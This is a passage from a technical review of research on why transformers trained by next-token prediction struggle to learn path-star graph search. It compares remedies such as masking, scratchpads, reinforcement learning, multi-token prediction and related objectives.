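If 8, 2 and 7 are all hidden, the model can predict 11 by stepping back from the goal. If only the 2 is hidden, it can predict the 7 by stepping forward twice from the 8. This also takes more than one step, but the hard token requires a backward search, and it is unclear how much searching forward helps the model learn to search backward. Random replacement also teaches the model not to rely on copying, because copying from a wrong node gives a wrong answer.

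Masking spans of neighbouring nodes with the mask token succeeded in 90% of runs on arms of five nodes, 45% on arms of seven and 10% on arms of nine, averaged over graphs with two to five arms. No type of masking was consistently best. Mixing mask tokens with random replacements did better on graphs with two arms of nine nodes (60% success) and three arms of nine nodes (80%), but it failed on graphs with four or five arms of only seven nodes.

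Masking also worked better when each arm's edges appeared in order. With five arms of nine nodes, masking and ordered edges together succeeded in 60% of runs, while masking alone succeeded in none. Ordered edges alone failed even on a smaller graph, with five arms of seven nodes. This suggests that the two changes help in different ways, with ordered edges making an arm easier for a decoder to trace and masking giving it shorter arms to train on.

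### Nearer goals and mixed lengths

A simpler change is to name a random node of the arm as the goal during training. The model still has to write the whole arm. The change worked in 16 of Frydenlund's 20 runs on five-node arms and in 60% of runs on seven-node arms.

In another set of runs, the graphs varied in size, with arms ranging from two nodes up to a set maximum. On a two-node arm, the hard token is the goal, so the model only has to copy it from the query. All runs succeeded when the maximum was five, but only 20% did when it was seven and 15% when it was nine.

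These tests also mixed arm lengths, which makes the results look somewhat better than they are. With a maximum of five nodes per arm, a model that got every shorter arm right could reach the 95% mark with only 80% accuracy on the five-node arms. With five arms and a maximum of seven nodes, no run succeeded, although all of them beat the 20% chance level by more than 10 percentage points. But a model could beat chance by that much by copying the goal on two-node arms and guessing on the rest, which would give it 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/5, or 33%.

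Varying the graphs helped only when it made the search shorter. When Frydenlund mixed graphs with different numbers of five-node arms, instead of varying the arms' length, no run succeeded. This is a useful control because a graph with fewer arms has fewer choices but needs just as many look-ups.

Training with nearer goals and training with mixed lengths both use ordinary teacher forcing, and the model can still use the copying rule for every easy token. Both are probably less efficient than masking, because each training example has only one hard token and so teaches a search of only one length, whereas a masked answer can contain several hard tokens.

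### Training on trees and testing on arms

Frydenlund also changed the shape of the graph. In a "split tree", an arm can divide in two, and one branch can divide again. Here is a small example, in which the goal is 7:

```
4 → 8 → 11 → 12
    8 → 2  → 7
```

The target now visits the whole arm instead of taking the direct path, and it leaves the branch with the goal until last, giving 4 8 11 12 2 7. After the 8, the model has to work out which branch contains the goal so that it can take the other one first. This choice is a small path-star problem with two arms. After the 12 there is no edge to follow, so the model has to go back to the 8 and take its other neighbour. The copying rule therefore can't predict the 11 or the 2.

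In training, 90% of the graphs were trees and 10% were path-star graphs, which were needed because the trees had shorter paths. The tests used only path-star graphs. All runs succeeded on arms of five nodes, 60% on arms of seven and 20% on arms of nine. The model learned the path-star task better when it trained mostly on trees, which contain short searches that the standard graphs lack.

Trees with more branches worked less well. When a node had several branches without the goal, the model could visit them in any order, and the training target divided its probability evenly among them. On arms of five and seven nodes, fewer than a quarter of runs succeeded, although over 90% beat chance by more than 10 points. Frydenlund suspects that the models learned from these even targets to guess evenly among the branches, as failing models do on the original task.

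### How far these methods scale

The success rates fall quickly as the arms get longer:

| Average success rate over two to five arms (%) | 5 nodes per arm | 7 nodes per arm | 9 nodes per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged data | 0 | 0 | not tested |
| Masked spans | 90 | 45 | 10 |
| Nearer goals | 80 | 60 | not tested |
| Mixed lengths up to this size | 100 | 20 | 15 |
| Split trees | 100 | 60 | 20 |

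On arms of 12 nodes, split trees never succeeded, even with two arms. More training might raise some of these numbers, since every split-tree run on arms of seven nodes was already well above chance. But 100 million examples is a lot for graphs of this size, and unsuccessful runs took up to a day on a small graphics processor. Frydenlund presents the methods as evidence that next-token training can learn the task, not as a practical way to teach search.

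The poor scaling probably isn't caused by the shape of the graph. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem on more general graphs, in which paths can split and rejoin. The model had to name the next node on a path from a start to a goal. They measured each example's difficulty by its "lookahead", roughly the number of steps a model must search to tell the right route from the others.

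Random graphs were poor training data because the lookahead was usually only one or two. A model trained on them had low accuracy when the lookahead was five. Saparov and colleagues therefore built a "balanced" dataset with equal numbers of examples at every lookahead up to 20 and no useful shortcuts. After 883 million examples, a six-layer transformer was almost perfect on graphs with up to 41 nodes. Another model, trained only on lookaheads up to 12, could also handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

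They then examined how the successful models searched. For each node, the network kept a set of other nodes which that node could reach (or be reached from), and each layer merged some of these sets. A set can double in size at every layer, so this is the faster method that Bachmann and Nagarajan had conceded might make path-star graphs tractable.

But training became unreliable as the graphs grew. In 14 runs of an eight-layer model at each graph size, the share that learned the task fell towards zero. Larger models did not consistently need fewer examples. Most of these models had no causal mask, but decoders showed the same pattern. All of them were tiny by the standards of language models, and Saparov and colleagues do not rule out that much larger ones might learn to search.

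They also trained a model on path-star graphs, and it learned to search, apparently contradicting the 2024 result. Frydenlund points out that the graphs' arms varied in length, so the training data included the shorter problems missing from the original data. The lack of a causal mask probably helped too.

### Is decomposition what was missing?

Frydenlund calls learning the search in parts "subtask decomposition" and concludes that the original task lacks it. Masking, nearer goals, mixed lengths and split trees all add shorter searches, though they have little else in common and two of them do nothing to prevent copying.

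Like Frydenlund, Bachmann and Nagarajan blame a lack of intermediate supervision, meaning a training signal for the steps between the goal and the hard token. Bachmann and Nagarajan look for that signal in the later tokens of the same answer, so they change what the model sees and predicts. Frydenlund shows that it can come from other examples, even when the later tokens don't provide it because the model can predict them by copying.

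If the signal for learning the hard decision can come from easier examples, and not only from the same answer, next-token training can succeed even where later tokens are easy to copy or deduce, as long as the training data contain enough of those examples. Frydenlund therefore expects the problem to be much weaker in complex tasks. That is plausible for arithmetic, where short sums occur alongside long ones, but less obvious for the plot twists in Bachmann and Nagarajan's story example. A short story isn't necessarily a shorter version of the planning problem in a novel, and neither paper tested this.

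Frydenlund also claims that decomposition is necessary, but the evidence does not establish this. When each arm's edges were in order, most runs on five-node arms succeeded without any shorter searches in the data. Decomposition is therefore one way to make the task learnable, and perhaps the only one tested that works with shuffled edges.

The concept is also loosely defined. The two-way choices in a split tree are not exact copies of a five-way choice, and forward searches past a masked node don't match the backward walk, but both seem to help. Frydenlund acknowledges this and says why decomposition should be needed is still an open question.

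### Writing the steps before the answer

Another way to teach the search in parts is to have the model write its working in a scratchpad before it answers. The simplest working for this task is the arm in reverse, which, as with reversed answers, never requires more than one look-up at a time. In Frydenlund's experiments, every run with this scratchpad learned the task, on all graphs with two to five arms and five, seven or nine nodes per arm. This is a good solution if the task designer knows the right order, but the results are little evidence of whether a model could find that order itself.

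Frydenlund therefore tried less helpful scratchpads. One listed the nodes of the correct arm in numerical order, so the model would write "2 4 7 8 11 12" and then the path 4 8 2 7 11 12. After the model has written the list, the hard token, 8, is easy to predict because it is the only neighbour of 4 on the list. Writing the list is harder because consecutive numbers on it usually share no edge, so the model has to find nodes at various distances from the goal.

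This scratchpad did better on long arms than any method in the table above. It succeeded in 75% of runs on arms of seven nodes, 55% on arms of nine, and 40% on two arms of 12. When it failed, the model had usually made a mistake in the list and then followed it to a wrong path.

In another version, the model could list the arm's nodes in any order. Listing them in reverse would have made the task trivial, but the model did not learn to do this. Frydenlund takes this as evidence that models don't learn even simple solutions without direct training on them. The experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because the training target gave equal probability to every node not yet listed, so a model that always chose the reverse order would have had a higher loss.

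The scratchpad that paired the first and last nodes of every arm gave the best support for Frydenlund's view that rebuilding an arm is harder than choosing one. It succeeded in 4 of 80 runs, all on graphs with two arms. On graphs with four arms, the model named the matching last node only a quarter of the time, even when given the correct first node. Its accuracy rose to a third for the next pair, then a half, then 100%, as it would if the model were guessing among the last nodes it had not yet used.

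A scratchpad helps if its individual steps are learnable, but extra space alone may not be enough. Frydenlund reports that Yin and colleagues got negative results in 2024 when they gave a model blank "thinking tokens" before the path. In principle, the model could have used those positions to work out the reverse path, but the tokens had no labels from which it could learn to do so.

Saparov and colleagues trained models to predict each move of a depth-first search. Even with the steps written out this way, learning became harder as the graphs grew, although three layers were enough for every size they tried. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation overall. Ma and Sojoudi proved that a transformer can learn such a search under idealised conditions, but their theorem doesn't establish that ordinary training will do so efficiently.

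### Inserting part of the future

Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, put information from later in a text before the point where a model needs it. Their method, Trelawney, copies a piece of the future into the training sequence between two special markers. For the path used above, with curly brackets in place of the markers, a training answer could be

```
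4 {7 11} 8 2 7 11 12
```

The model now has to predict the 7 right after the 4, before the 8 or the 2 has appeared. It can't copy the 7 from the node before it, but it can find the 7 by stepping back from the goal, which takes two look-ups instead of the four needed to reach the 8. Getting from the 7 to the 8 takes another two, so the inserted piece splits one long search into two shorter ones.

Thankaraj and colleagues left the hard token and the goal out of the inserted piece. Only half of the training examples had an insertion. They trained the model with the normal next-token loss but did not apply it to the opening marker. At test time, the model could write the path directly, or the software could insert the opening marker and let the model write its own subgoal first. A user could also supply the subgoal.

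They trained a language model with about a billion parameters, Llama 3.2 1B, on 200,000 path-star graphs in the original format. These are its accuracies on 5,000 new graphs of each size, using insertions of varying length and position:

| Training and generation (accuracy in %) | G(2, 5) | G(5, 5) | G(20, 5) | G(2, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 50 | 20 | 5 | 50 |
| Trelawney, path written directly | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
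| Trelawney, model writes a subgoal first | 100 | 100 | 100 | 91 |

On five-node arms, the model didn't need to write a subgoal at test time, because training on the altered examples had also taught it to make the hard choice directly. On ten-node arms, it still guessed unless it wrote a subgoal first.

Results also depended on the model. Mamba learned the two smaller graphs but stayed at chance on the other two. A Llama model with three billion parameters solved all four with Trelawney, even when it wrote the path directly. It even solved G(2, 5) and G(5, 5) with standard next-token training, but stayed at chance on G(20, 5) and G(2, 10). Thankaraj and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at computing things before they need them. They report only the best of several learning rates, so it is hard to tell how reliable this success is. Still, it shows that a pretrained model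 can sometimes learn the choice from the original data, even when copying is available and the training set has no shorter examples.

The method is harder to apply when nobody knows where the hard decision is. For stories, Thankaraj and colleagues chose the insertion points at random and described a later sentence as the goal. GPT-4, used as the judge, picked the Trelawney model's stories 77% of the time over those from a standard model given examples in its prompt. But when both models continued a story without a stated goal, GPT-4 picked the Trelawney model's version only 40% of the time, and its explanations mostly concerned the endings. So training on the altered text made the model easier to steer but somewhat worse at ordinary story writing.

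### Reinforcement learning when worked solutions are rare

Real training data often contain a few worked solutions among many answers given without working. A model can learn the method from the worked solutions and still not use it, because answers without working are more common. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) shows how reinforcement learning can fix this. In the experiments, the model generated answers, an automatic check rewarded the correct ones, and further training made rewarded answers more likely.

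The main task was the parity of 50 random bits. A short training answer gave only the final parity, while a long one gave the running parity after every bit. For the bits 1 0 1 1, the short answer would be 1 and the long one would be 1 1 0 1. As in the earlier parity results, only the answers with written steps are easy to learn from.

Suppose 25% of the training answers are long. The model soon learns to write long, correct answers 25% of the time and short guesses the other 75%. Half of the guesses are right, so the model is right 62.5% of the time if it samples its answers. But if it always takes the most probable token, it never writes a long answer.

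To see why, take 100 typical answers, 25 long and 75 short. All the long ones start with the first bit, and so do about half of the short ones, or 37.5. After writing the first bit, the model is therefore more likely to stop (37.5 cases) than to go on (25 cases), so it stops, and its answer is no better than chance. In general, if p is the share of long answers, the model stops when (1 − p)/2 is greater than p, that is, when p is below one third. Tsilivis and colleagues proved this threshold for a simplified model and found the same one in transformers.

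The simplest form of reinforcement learning they used trains the model only on the correct answers. Of the 100 answers, that leaves 25 long and 37.5 short ones, so the long share rises from 25% to 40%. This is above the threshold, and the model now writes out its steps by default. If only 1% of the original answers were long, the odds of a long answer would start at 1 to 99 and double each round, passing the threshold after six rounds.

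In the experiments, next-token training alone was still at chance after more than ten million examples. Reinforcement learning then brought the model close to 100% accuracy with a tiny fraction as many. The model had already learned the calculation from the long answers, so reinforcement learning didn't have to teach it. If reinforcement learning started before the model had learned the steps, the answers could become longer without becoming correct.

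The same limit appeared in multiplication. With seven-digit numbers and worked solutions in 10% of the examples, models trained on next-token prediction did not learn the long method in any of three runs, and reinforcement learning failed as well. Reinforcement learning worked in easier settings, and it also helped a pretrained Llama model on school mathematics problems. With worked solutions in 5% of the examples, that model reached the accuracy of one trained with worked solutions in every example.

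On path-star graphs, the equivalent would be a dataset in which a few answers write the arm backwards before writing it forwards. A model that learned this method would be right whenever it used it, but only 1/d of the time when it guessed, where d is the number of arms. If each round of training kept only the model's correct answers, the odds of using the method would grow by a factor of d per round. With five arms and 1% of answers using the method at the start, it would become more common than guessing after three rounds.

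Without any worked answers, a reward adds very little. A model that guesses among five arms does get rewarded, in one case out of five. But the rewarded answers are the same correct paths that were already in its training data. The calculation confirms this. If the model follows its chosen arm without error, its average reward is p_c, the probability of the correct first node. In the notation used earlier for the output gradient, the reward changes with the score of node k as

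∂p_c/∂zₖ = p_c (yₖ − pₖ)

This update equals the ordinary next-token loss update multiplied by p_c, which is one fifth for a model that guesses among five arms. Like the next-token update, it cancels across different goals. Reinforcement learning can therefore help such a model only if the model sometimes writes useful steps before it chooses an arm.

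## Changing the objective so that the model predicts further ahead

Changing the loss can also supply the missing steps. In multi-token prediction, the model predicts several future tokens from each position instead of one. The training text stays the same, and at test time the model can still generate one token at a time.

In the usual design, which Gloeckle and colleagues introduced for large language models in 2024, a shared transformer computes one internal state at each position and k output heads read from it. The first head predicts the next token, the second head predicts the token after that, and so on. The loss at position i of the answer is

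−(1/k) [ log P₁(rᵢ₊₁ | x, r₁, …, rᵢ) + log P₂(rᵢ₊₂ | x, r₁, …, rᵢ) + … + log Pₖ(rᵢ₊ₖ | x, r₁, …, rᵢ) ]

where Pₘ is the probability from head m. With k = 1, this is the next-token loss. The correct earlier tokens stay in the input, whereas teacherless training hides them all.

### What the second head has to work out

Here are the targets for the ten-node graph, with answer 4 8 2 7 and two heads:

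| Last node revealed | First head's target | Second head's target |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8, two look-ups back from the goal | 2, one look-up back from the goal |
| 8 | 2, by the copying rule | 7, by copying the goal |
| 2 | 7, by either kind of copying | none |

The important addition is the 2 in the first row. No edge joins 4 to 2, so the model can't find the 2 with a single look-up from the revealed node. Following two edges forwards from 4 leads to 2, 1 or 10, and a model that guesses evenly among these has a loss of ln 3, or 1.10. One look-up back from the goal reduces that loss to zero. Both heads read the same internal state, so if that state contains the 2, the model needs only one more look-up to find the 8.

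Two heads help less on a long arm. If the path is 4 8 2 7 11 12, the second head has to predict the 2 from the 4, which takes three look-ups back from the goal, one fewer than the hard token. The second head's targets get easier later in the path. From the 2, it has to predict the 11, which is one look-up back from the 12. But it could also follow two edges forwards from the 2, and on a very long arm the forward route is shorter at most positions. The model might then learn a two-edge version of the copying rule. Adding more heads reduces this problem because each new head's target at the start node is closer to the goal. With l − 1 heads, the last one only has to copy the goal.

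Frydenlund explains the benefit of predicting future tokens as another case of subtask decomposition. All targets beyond the next node require several look-ups, and the search at each node includes the smaller search needed at the following node.

### Results on arms, trees and puzzles

Huang and colleagues trained a transformer with 16 million parameters on graphs with two arms of five nodes. With 500,000 training graphs, training the model to predict two tokens was enough for 100% accuracy, while next-token training stayed at 50%, averaged over three runs. They used only the first head to generate answers, so the extra head had improved the model's ordinary next-token predictions.

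Huang and colleagues then tried binary trees, in which every node on the way to the goal has two branches. The revealed node never determines the next one, so the copying rule doesn't work. Models trained on next-token prediction began to learn this task and improved as data and model size increased. Models trained on multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, especially when data or model size was limited. The researchers conclude that multi-token prediction does more than prevent the copying shortcut.

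The result supports that conclusion, but the paper notes that the number of trees of this size is finite, so a large model trained on 500,000 examples might memorise them all. The comparison is therefore most informative when data are scarce. The partial success of next-token training also fits Frydenlund's account, because the last choices in a tree are close to the goal, so the model can learn from short searches.

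The other two tests were puzzles. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 19 from 11, 14, 40 and 97 as (97 − 40) / (14 − 11). In 3-SAT, it has to choose true or false for each of several variables so that every clause in a list holds. Huang and colleagues used seven variables and 45 clauses. The clauses rule out most of the 128 possible assignments, and the right value for the first variable depends on the rest.

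| Tokens predicted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown accuracy (%) | 60.3 | 60.4 | 63.2 | 62.1 | 62.8 | 63.2 | 64.9 |
| 3-SAT accuracy (%) | 10.4 | 28.2 | 69.5 | 63.1 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 87.5 |

The gain is very large on 3-SAT but under five percentage points on Countdown, where the figures are each model's best result at any point in training. The effect was much larger in a different Countdown experiment, in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. A model trained only to predict the next token solved 33.1% of problems whose targets had not appeared in training, and predicting eight additional tokens raised this to 57.3%.

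In that experiment, most of the false equations came last. A model would combine the first numbers in a way that could not reach the target, then write a false equation to reach it anyway. This is a little like starting down the wrong arm of a path-star graph, except that here the model ends its answer with the right number.

### How an extra head trains the first layer

Huang and colleagues explain the advantage with the small two-layer network in which, as they had proved, next-token training moves the first layer's attention away from the goal. Here again is their example prompt, with goal 0, start 3 and answer 3 6 0:

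```
3 7 6 0 7 2 3 6 0 3
```

The two tokens to predict after the 3 are 6 and 0.

The first head reads the output of the second layer and has to predict the 6. The second head reads the output of the first layer and has to predict the 0. The second head's loss therefore trains the first layer directly, so an untrained second layer can't distort the signal. Huang and colleagues call this gradient decoupling.

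At the start of training, the last token attends equally to all ten tokens, with a weight of 0.1 each. The probability that the second head gives to 0 is the total attention on copies of 0. There are two, one in the edge list and one in the query, so the probability is 0.2. Gradient descent changes each position's attention score at a rate equal to

(its share of the attention on correct tokens) − (its attention)

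The token just before the last is always the goal, so its share is one half and its score rises at a rate of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The proof treats the other copy as equally likely to be at any of the eight places in the edge list. Each place therefore has an average share of one sixteenth, and its score falls at a rate of about 0.04. Attention moves to the goal, and the gap between the scores keeps growing.

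In this network, the first layer's attention scores depend only on the distance between two tokens. Once the last token learns to attend to the one before it, every other token does the same. The first layer therefore attends to the 6 when it processes the 0 in the edge "6 0".

In the next step of the proof, the first layer is frozen and the second is trained with the first head's loss. At the last position, the first layer supplies the goal, 0, as the token to search for. The second layer learns to attend to the matching 0 in the edge list, where the first layer has stored the hard token, 6, and to output that 6. It also has to learn to ignore the 0 in the query, because the token before that 0 is whichever one ended the edge list.

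This is a clear mechanism, but the network is far simpler than a normal transformer:

- It has only one attention head per layer, and each output head reads from a preselected part of the network.
- The proof trains the layers one after the other, each with a single part of the loss. Real training uses all the parts at once.
- The goal is always the second node of its edge, so it can't really be anywhere in the edge list. Correcting this would change the numbers but not the direction of the update.
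- The finished network finds the hard token but can't complete the path. Given the 6, it writes 6 again instead of 0, and the gradient that should correct this is almost zero.

The length of the arms matters most. On three-node arms, the second token after the start is the goal, which is always in the same place in the prompt. On five-node arms, the second token is a node in the middle of the arm, and the second head has to search for it. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why predicting two tokens worked on five-node arms.

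In a more realistic test, Huang and colleagues trained a standard eight-layer transformer on a million graphs with five arms of five nodes. With next-token training, it reached 97% accuracy on the training graphs but 20% on new ones, and it attended mostly to the start node when predicting the hard token. With three-token prediction, it reached 100% on both sets and attended strongly to the goal in its third and fourth layers. This fits a backward search, although attention maps alone can't prove that the model does one.

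### Other ways of predicting ahead

The copying rule needs both the revealed node and the edge list. Several alternatives to multi-token prediction make it harder to use the two together.

Joint multi-token prediction, which Ahn, Lamb and Langford proposed in 2025, still reveals the tokens in between. To predict the 2 in the ten-node graph, a small added module receives the revealed 8 and the main model's internal state at the 4. The module has no access to the edge list, so the state at the 4 has to contain whatever is needed to get from 8 to 2. This encourages the model to work out the path early, but does not strictly force it to choose an arm, since a large enough state could store the next step on every arm.

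Next-latent prediction, or NextLat, has a similar bottleneck but a different target. A small network receives the state at the 4 and the revealed 8, and has to predict the main model's own internal state at the 8. The loss is

L = L_next-token + λ₁ L_state + λ₂ L_KL

L_state measures the distance between the predicted and actual states, and L_KL compares the next-token probabilities that each produces. The small network can run repeatedly on its own predictions to predict states further ahead. It is needed only during training.

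*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* proves that if a model minimises both the next-token loss and the state-prediction error, its states are "belief states", summaries of the past that keep all the information useful for predicting the future. Like the chain rule, this result describes an ideal model and doesn't guarantee that training will find it. A perfect next-token predictor would also choose the right arm on path-star graphs, so the case for NextLat depends on experiments.

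The Belief State Transformer, from Hu and colleagues, uses one transformer to read a beginning of the sequence and another to read an ending in reverse. From both, the model predicts the token after the beginning and the token before the ending. If the ending is just the goal, 7, the token before it is 2, one look-up back. If the ending is 2 7, the token before it is 8. Each backward look-up therefore has its own label. But the number of ways to pair a beginning with an ending grows with the square of the sequence length.

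NextLat's developers compared the resources needed to train language models of about 1.3 billion parameters. Where two numbers appear, the first is for one additional token or state and the second is for eight.

| Objective | Parameters during training (billions) | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 1.32 | 3.09 |
| Multi-token prediction | 1.37 / 1.72 | 2.80 / 1.70 |
| Joint multi-token prediction | 1.34 | 3.15 / 2.02 |
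| Next-latent prediction | 1.40 | 3.09 / 1.73 |
| Belief State Transformer | 2.57 | 0.89 |

The Belief State Transformer was the slowest even though they trained it on only a tenth of the possible pairs.

Semformer, which Yin and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives the model special planning tokens. A separate network compresses the future answer into a code, and the model learns to produce that code at the planning tokens, whereas blank thinking tokens have no training target. The extra network increases the compute needed for training. According to Frydenlund, a much simpler baseline in the same work did nearly as well and solved the task in most cases. This baseline only had to predict which nodes belonged to the answer, in no particular order.

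Frydenlund's own variant also predicts the order. At the 4, the model should give 8 a higher score than 2, and 2 a higher score than 7. For each pair of nodes a and b in which a comes first, the loss is

max(0, 1 − (score of a − score of b))

so it is zero once a leads by at least 1. The loss also ranks all three nodes above every node outside the arm. Frydenlund found this second condition crucial, and it addresses the failure directly, since a model that guesses gives 8, 9 and 5 equal scores. The ranking loss worked better than the unordered version. It also worked better than spreading the target probability over future nodes with fixed, decreasing weights, probably because that gave distant nodes too little weight.

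Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026) developed a similar idea for ordinary text in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*. In token-order prediction (TOP), a token's score drops by 1 for each step further into the future, and tokens that don't appear within a set window get no score. A softmax turns these scores into target probabilities. At the 4, the targets are 67% for 8, 24% for 2 and 9% for 7.

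Zuhri and colleagues argue that predicting the exact token at a distant position is too hard to be a useful extra task. When they trained a small model with 16 prediction heads, each head had a higher loss than the one before it. Token order prediction (TOP) needs only one extra output layer, however far ahead it predicts, while their version of multi-token prediction needs an extra transformer layer for every additional token.

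Discrete diffusion models also change the order of generation. They start with a masked answer and fill it in over several passes through the network. On a path-star graph, such a model could write the goal first and then work backwards, so that each step needs only one look-up. None of the comparisons covered here tested a diffusion model on this task. The closest evidence is that Frydenlund's encoder-only models, which also learned by predicting hidden nodes, solved small graphs.

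### Conflicting results on path-star graphs

In the table below, rows with no stated number of node labels come from Huang and colleagues, rows with 30 labels from Zuhri and colleagues, rows with 100 labels from the NextLat experiments, and the last row from Frydenlund.

| Objective | Graphs | Node labels | Training graphs | Model size | Accuracy on new graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens | G(2, 5) | not stated | 500,000 | 16M parameters | 100% |
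| Three tokens | G(5, 5) | not stated | 1 million | 25M parameters | 100% |
| Two tokens | G(3, 5); G(5, 5) | 30 | 300,000 | 16.0M parameters | 59.0%; 0.1% |
| Four tokens | G(3, 5); G(5, 5) | 30 | 300,000 | 19.6M parameters | 100%; 19.5% |
| Four tokens, DeepSeek version | G(3, 5); G(5, 5) | 30 | 300,000 | 20.7M parameters | 33.6%; 19.3% |
| TOP | G(3, 5); G(5, 5) | 30 | 300,000 | 14.2M parameters | 100%; 100% |
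| Multi-token or joint prediction | G(2, 10); G(5, 5); G(7, 7) | 100 | 200,000 | 12 layers | did not solve all three |
| Belief State Transformer | G(2, 10); G(5, 5); G(7, 7) | 100 | 200,000 | two transformers | solved the first two |
| NextLat | G(2, 10); G(5, 5); G(7, 7) | 100 | 200,000 | 12 layers | close to 100% on all three |
| Ranking future nodes | two to five arms, five or more nodes | one per node | 100 million, all fresh | 8 layers | learned small graphs only |

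The results conflict most on G(5, 5), where predicting three tokens gave 100% in one study and predicting four gave 19.5% in another. Looking further ahead can't explain the failure, since the fourth token is the goal. The number of labels probably doesn't explain it either, because Huang and colleagues' example prompt contains node numbers as high as 74, which suggests that their task was harder in this respect.

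The amount of training is a more likely explanation. Huang and colleagues used over three times as many graphs as Zuhri and colleagues. The batch sizes imply about 39,000 updates for Huang and colleagues' model and about 7,300 for Zuhri and colleagues' models. On two-arm graphs, Huang and colleagues found that multi-token prediction pulled ahead of next-token training as the dataset grew, so a smaller dataset could well hide its advantage.

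The heads differed too. Huang and colleagues used simple linear heads, so the shared network had to do nearly all the computation. In Zuhri and colleagues' version, each head has its own transformer layer and can do part of the search there, but the first head can't use the result. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time.

Some failures also have little to do with choosing an arm. On G(5, 5), where chance is 20%, Zuhri and colleagues' next-token and two-token models scored 0.1%, so they had not learned to follow edges reliably. The four-token model scored at chance, which fits the usual pattern of copying and guessing.

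The DeepSeek version also lets its later heads use the copying rule again. It arranges the heads in a chain and gives each later head the correct token just before its target, so the second head receives the 8 when it has to predict the 2. That head is a transformer layer that can attend to the prompt, so it can apply the copying rule there. This probably explains why the DeepSeek version stayed at chance on all the graphs with five-node arms, although Zuhri and colleagues don't test that explanation. It reached 100% on graphs with three-node arms, where the second token is the goal and the hard token is one look-up away.

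The NextLat experiments conflict with earlier work for a different reason, the fixed training set described above. They also used 100 node labels, rather than the 50 in the original tests of the Belief State Transformer and of joint prediction, which makes overfitting more likely. The multi-token models did predict far enough ahead to reach the goal, and the researchers tried six weights for the extra loss. NextLat's success is therefore as much evidence about learning from limited data as about planning. The result is still strong, since it held over five random seeds, and adding the objective to Mamba also improved its accuracy considerably on G(5, 5).

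### Is the task a fair test of new methods?

Frydenlund argues that researchers shouldn't use the path-star task to judge new planning methods. Small changes to the data make the task learnable with ordinary next-token training, so beating that baseline on the original data doesn't show that a model needs a new objective or architecture. Frydenlund also doubts that graph search is a good stand-in for other kinds of search. He or she applies the same warning to the ranking loss and doesn't claim that it improves planning in general.

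The conflicting results support this objection, because the same method goes from chance to 100% between studies that differ in dataset size, training time and head design. A fairer comparison would give every method the same data and include next-token training with masked answers or nearer goals as a baseline. Of the experiments in the table, only Frydenlund's include such baselines, but those experiments don't test separate prediction heads, TOP or NextLat.

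The task can also hide a method's drawbacks. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tiny linear model trained on two paths that end at the same place, A → C → E and B → D → E. With next-token training, the model learned only the steps it had seen. When it also had to predict two steps ahead, it gave more weight to the step from A to D, which does not exist. C and D both lead to E, so stepping from A to either one helps the model predict that E comes two steps after A.

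Zhong and colleagues call such errors structural hallucinations. A path-star graph can't reveal them because its arms never meet. They may be a minor problem in practice. In the NextLat experiments on simulated taxi routes through Manhattan, where routes often cross, 98.1% of routes were valid with multi-token prediction, compared with 97.0% with next-token training.

### Use in large models

Multi-token prediction is now common in large language models. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3 and V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models that use it. Their developers add it to next-token training and keep the original loss.

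Planning is part of the reason, but Teoh gives more weight to speed. In speculative decoding, the extra heads draft several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass, keeping only those that agree with its own next-token predictions. The extra heads therefore speed up generation without changing which tokens are chosen, so drafting won't help if the model can't choose the right arm with its first head.

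The method that speeds up generation most isn't necessarily the best for teaching a model to look ahead. In Zuhri and colleagues' tests with seven-billion-parameter models, the DeepSeek version had about 3 tokens accepted per pass, compared with 2 to 2.5 for ordinary multi-token prediction and about 1.5 for TOP. But on the five-node path-star graphs, TOP succeeded and the DeepSeek version failed. A method's wide adoption is therefore not evidence that models trained with it have overcome the problem with hard tokens.

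Training a model to predict further ahead can also make it slightly worse at ordinary text. In the NextLat study's 1.3-billion-parameter models, training to predict one additional token raised perplexity, a measure of next-token error, from 10.52 to 10.90, and average accuracy on standard benchmarks hardly changed. Zuhri and colleagues' largest multi-token model did worse than the next-token model on seven of nine benchmarks, while TOP did better on seven.

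Teoh traces part of this cost to noise in the gradient. Let p be the extra head's prediction for some token, q the model's later next-token prediction for the same token, and y the one-hot target. The gradient at the output is then

p − y = (p − q) + (q − y)

The first part pulls the extra head towards what the model will predict once it has seen the tokens in between. The second part is the error in that later prediction. In ordinary text, much of this error is noise, because several tokens could reasonably come next. Teoh removes the second part from the gradient that reaches the extra heads and the shared network. In models with 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters, this lowered next-token perplexity and made speculative decoding faster than standard multi-token prediction did.

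On a path-star graph, the second part would vanish without any such change. Once the model has learned the copying rule, it predicts the 2 almost perfectly after seeing the 8, so q is nearly equal to y. The second head would then get an accurate target for the 2 one step earlier, from the same rule that makes the 2 useless as a next-token label.

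## Judging whether large language models are affected

Most of the models in the path-star experiments were small, and nearly all of them trained on little besides path-star graphs. Large language models train on an enormous mix of text and often write out their reasoning before they answer, so results on the puzzle don't automatically apply to them. The earlier experiments suggest four questions to ask about a task:

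1. Does an early token depend on later ones?
2. Are the later tokens easy to predict once the earlier ones have been revealed?
3. Does the early token come before any of the steps that lead to it?
4. Do the training data lack easier versions of the same decision?

A task is exposed to the failure if all four answers are yes, as they are for the original path-star task. Changing any one of the answers can make the task learnable. Writing the path backwards removes the dependence on later tokens, and teacherless training makes the later tokens hard to predict again. A scratchpad puts the intermediate steps before the hard decision, and nearer goals provide easier versions of the task.

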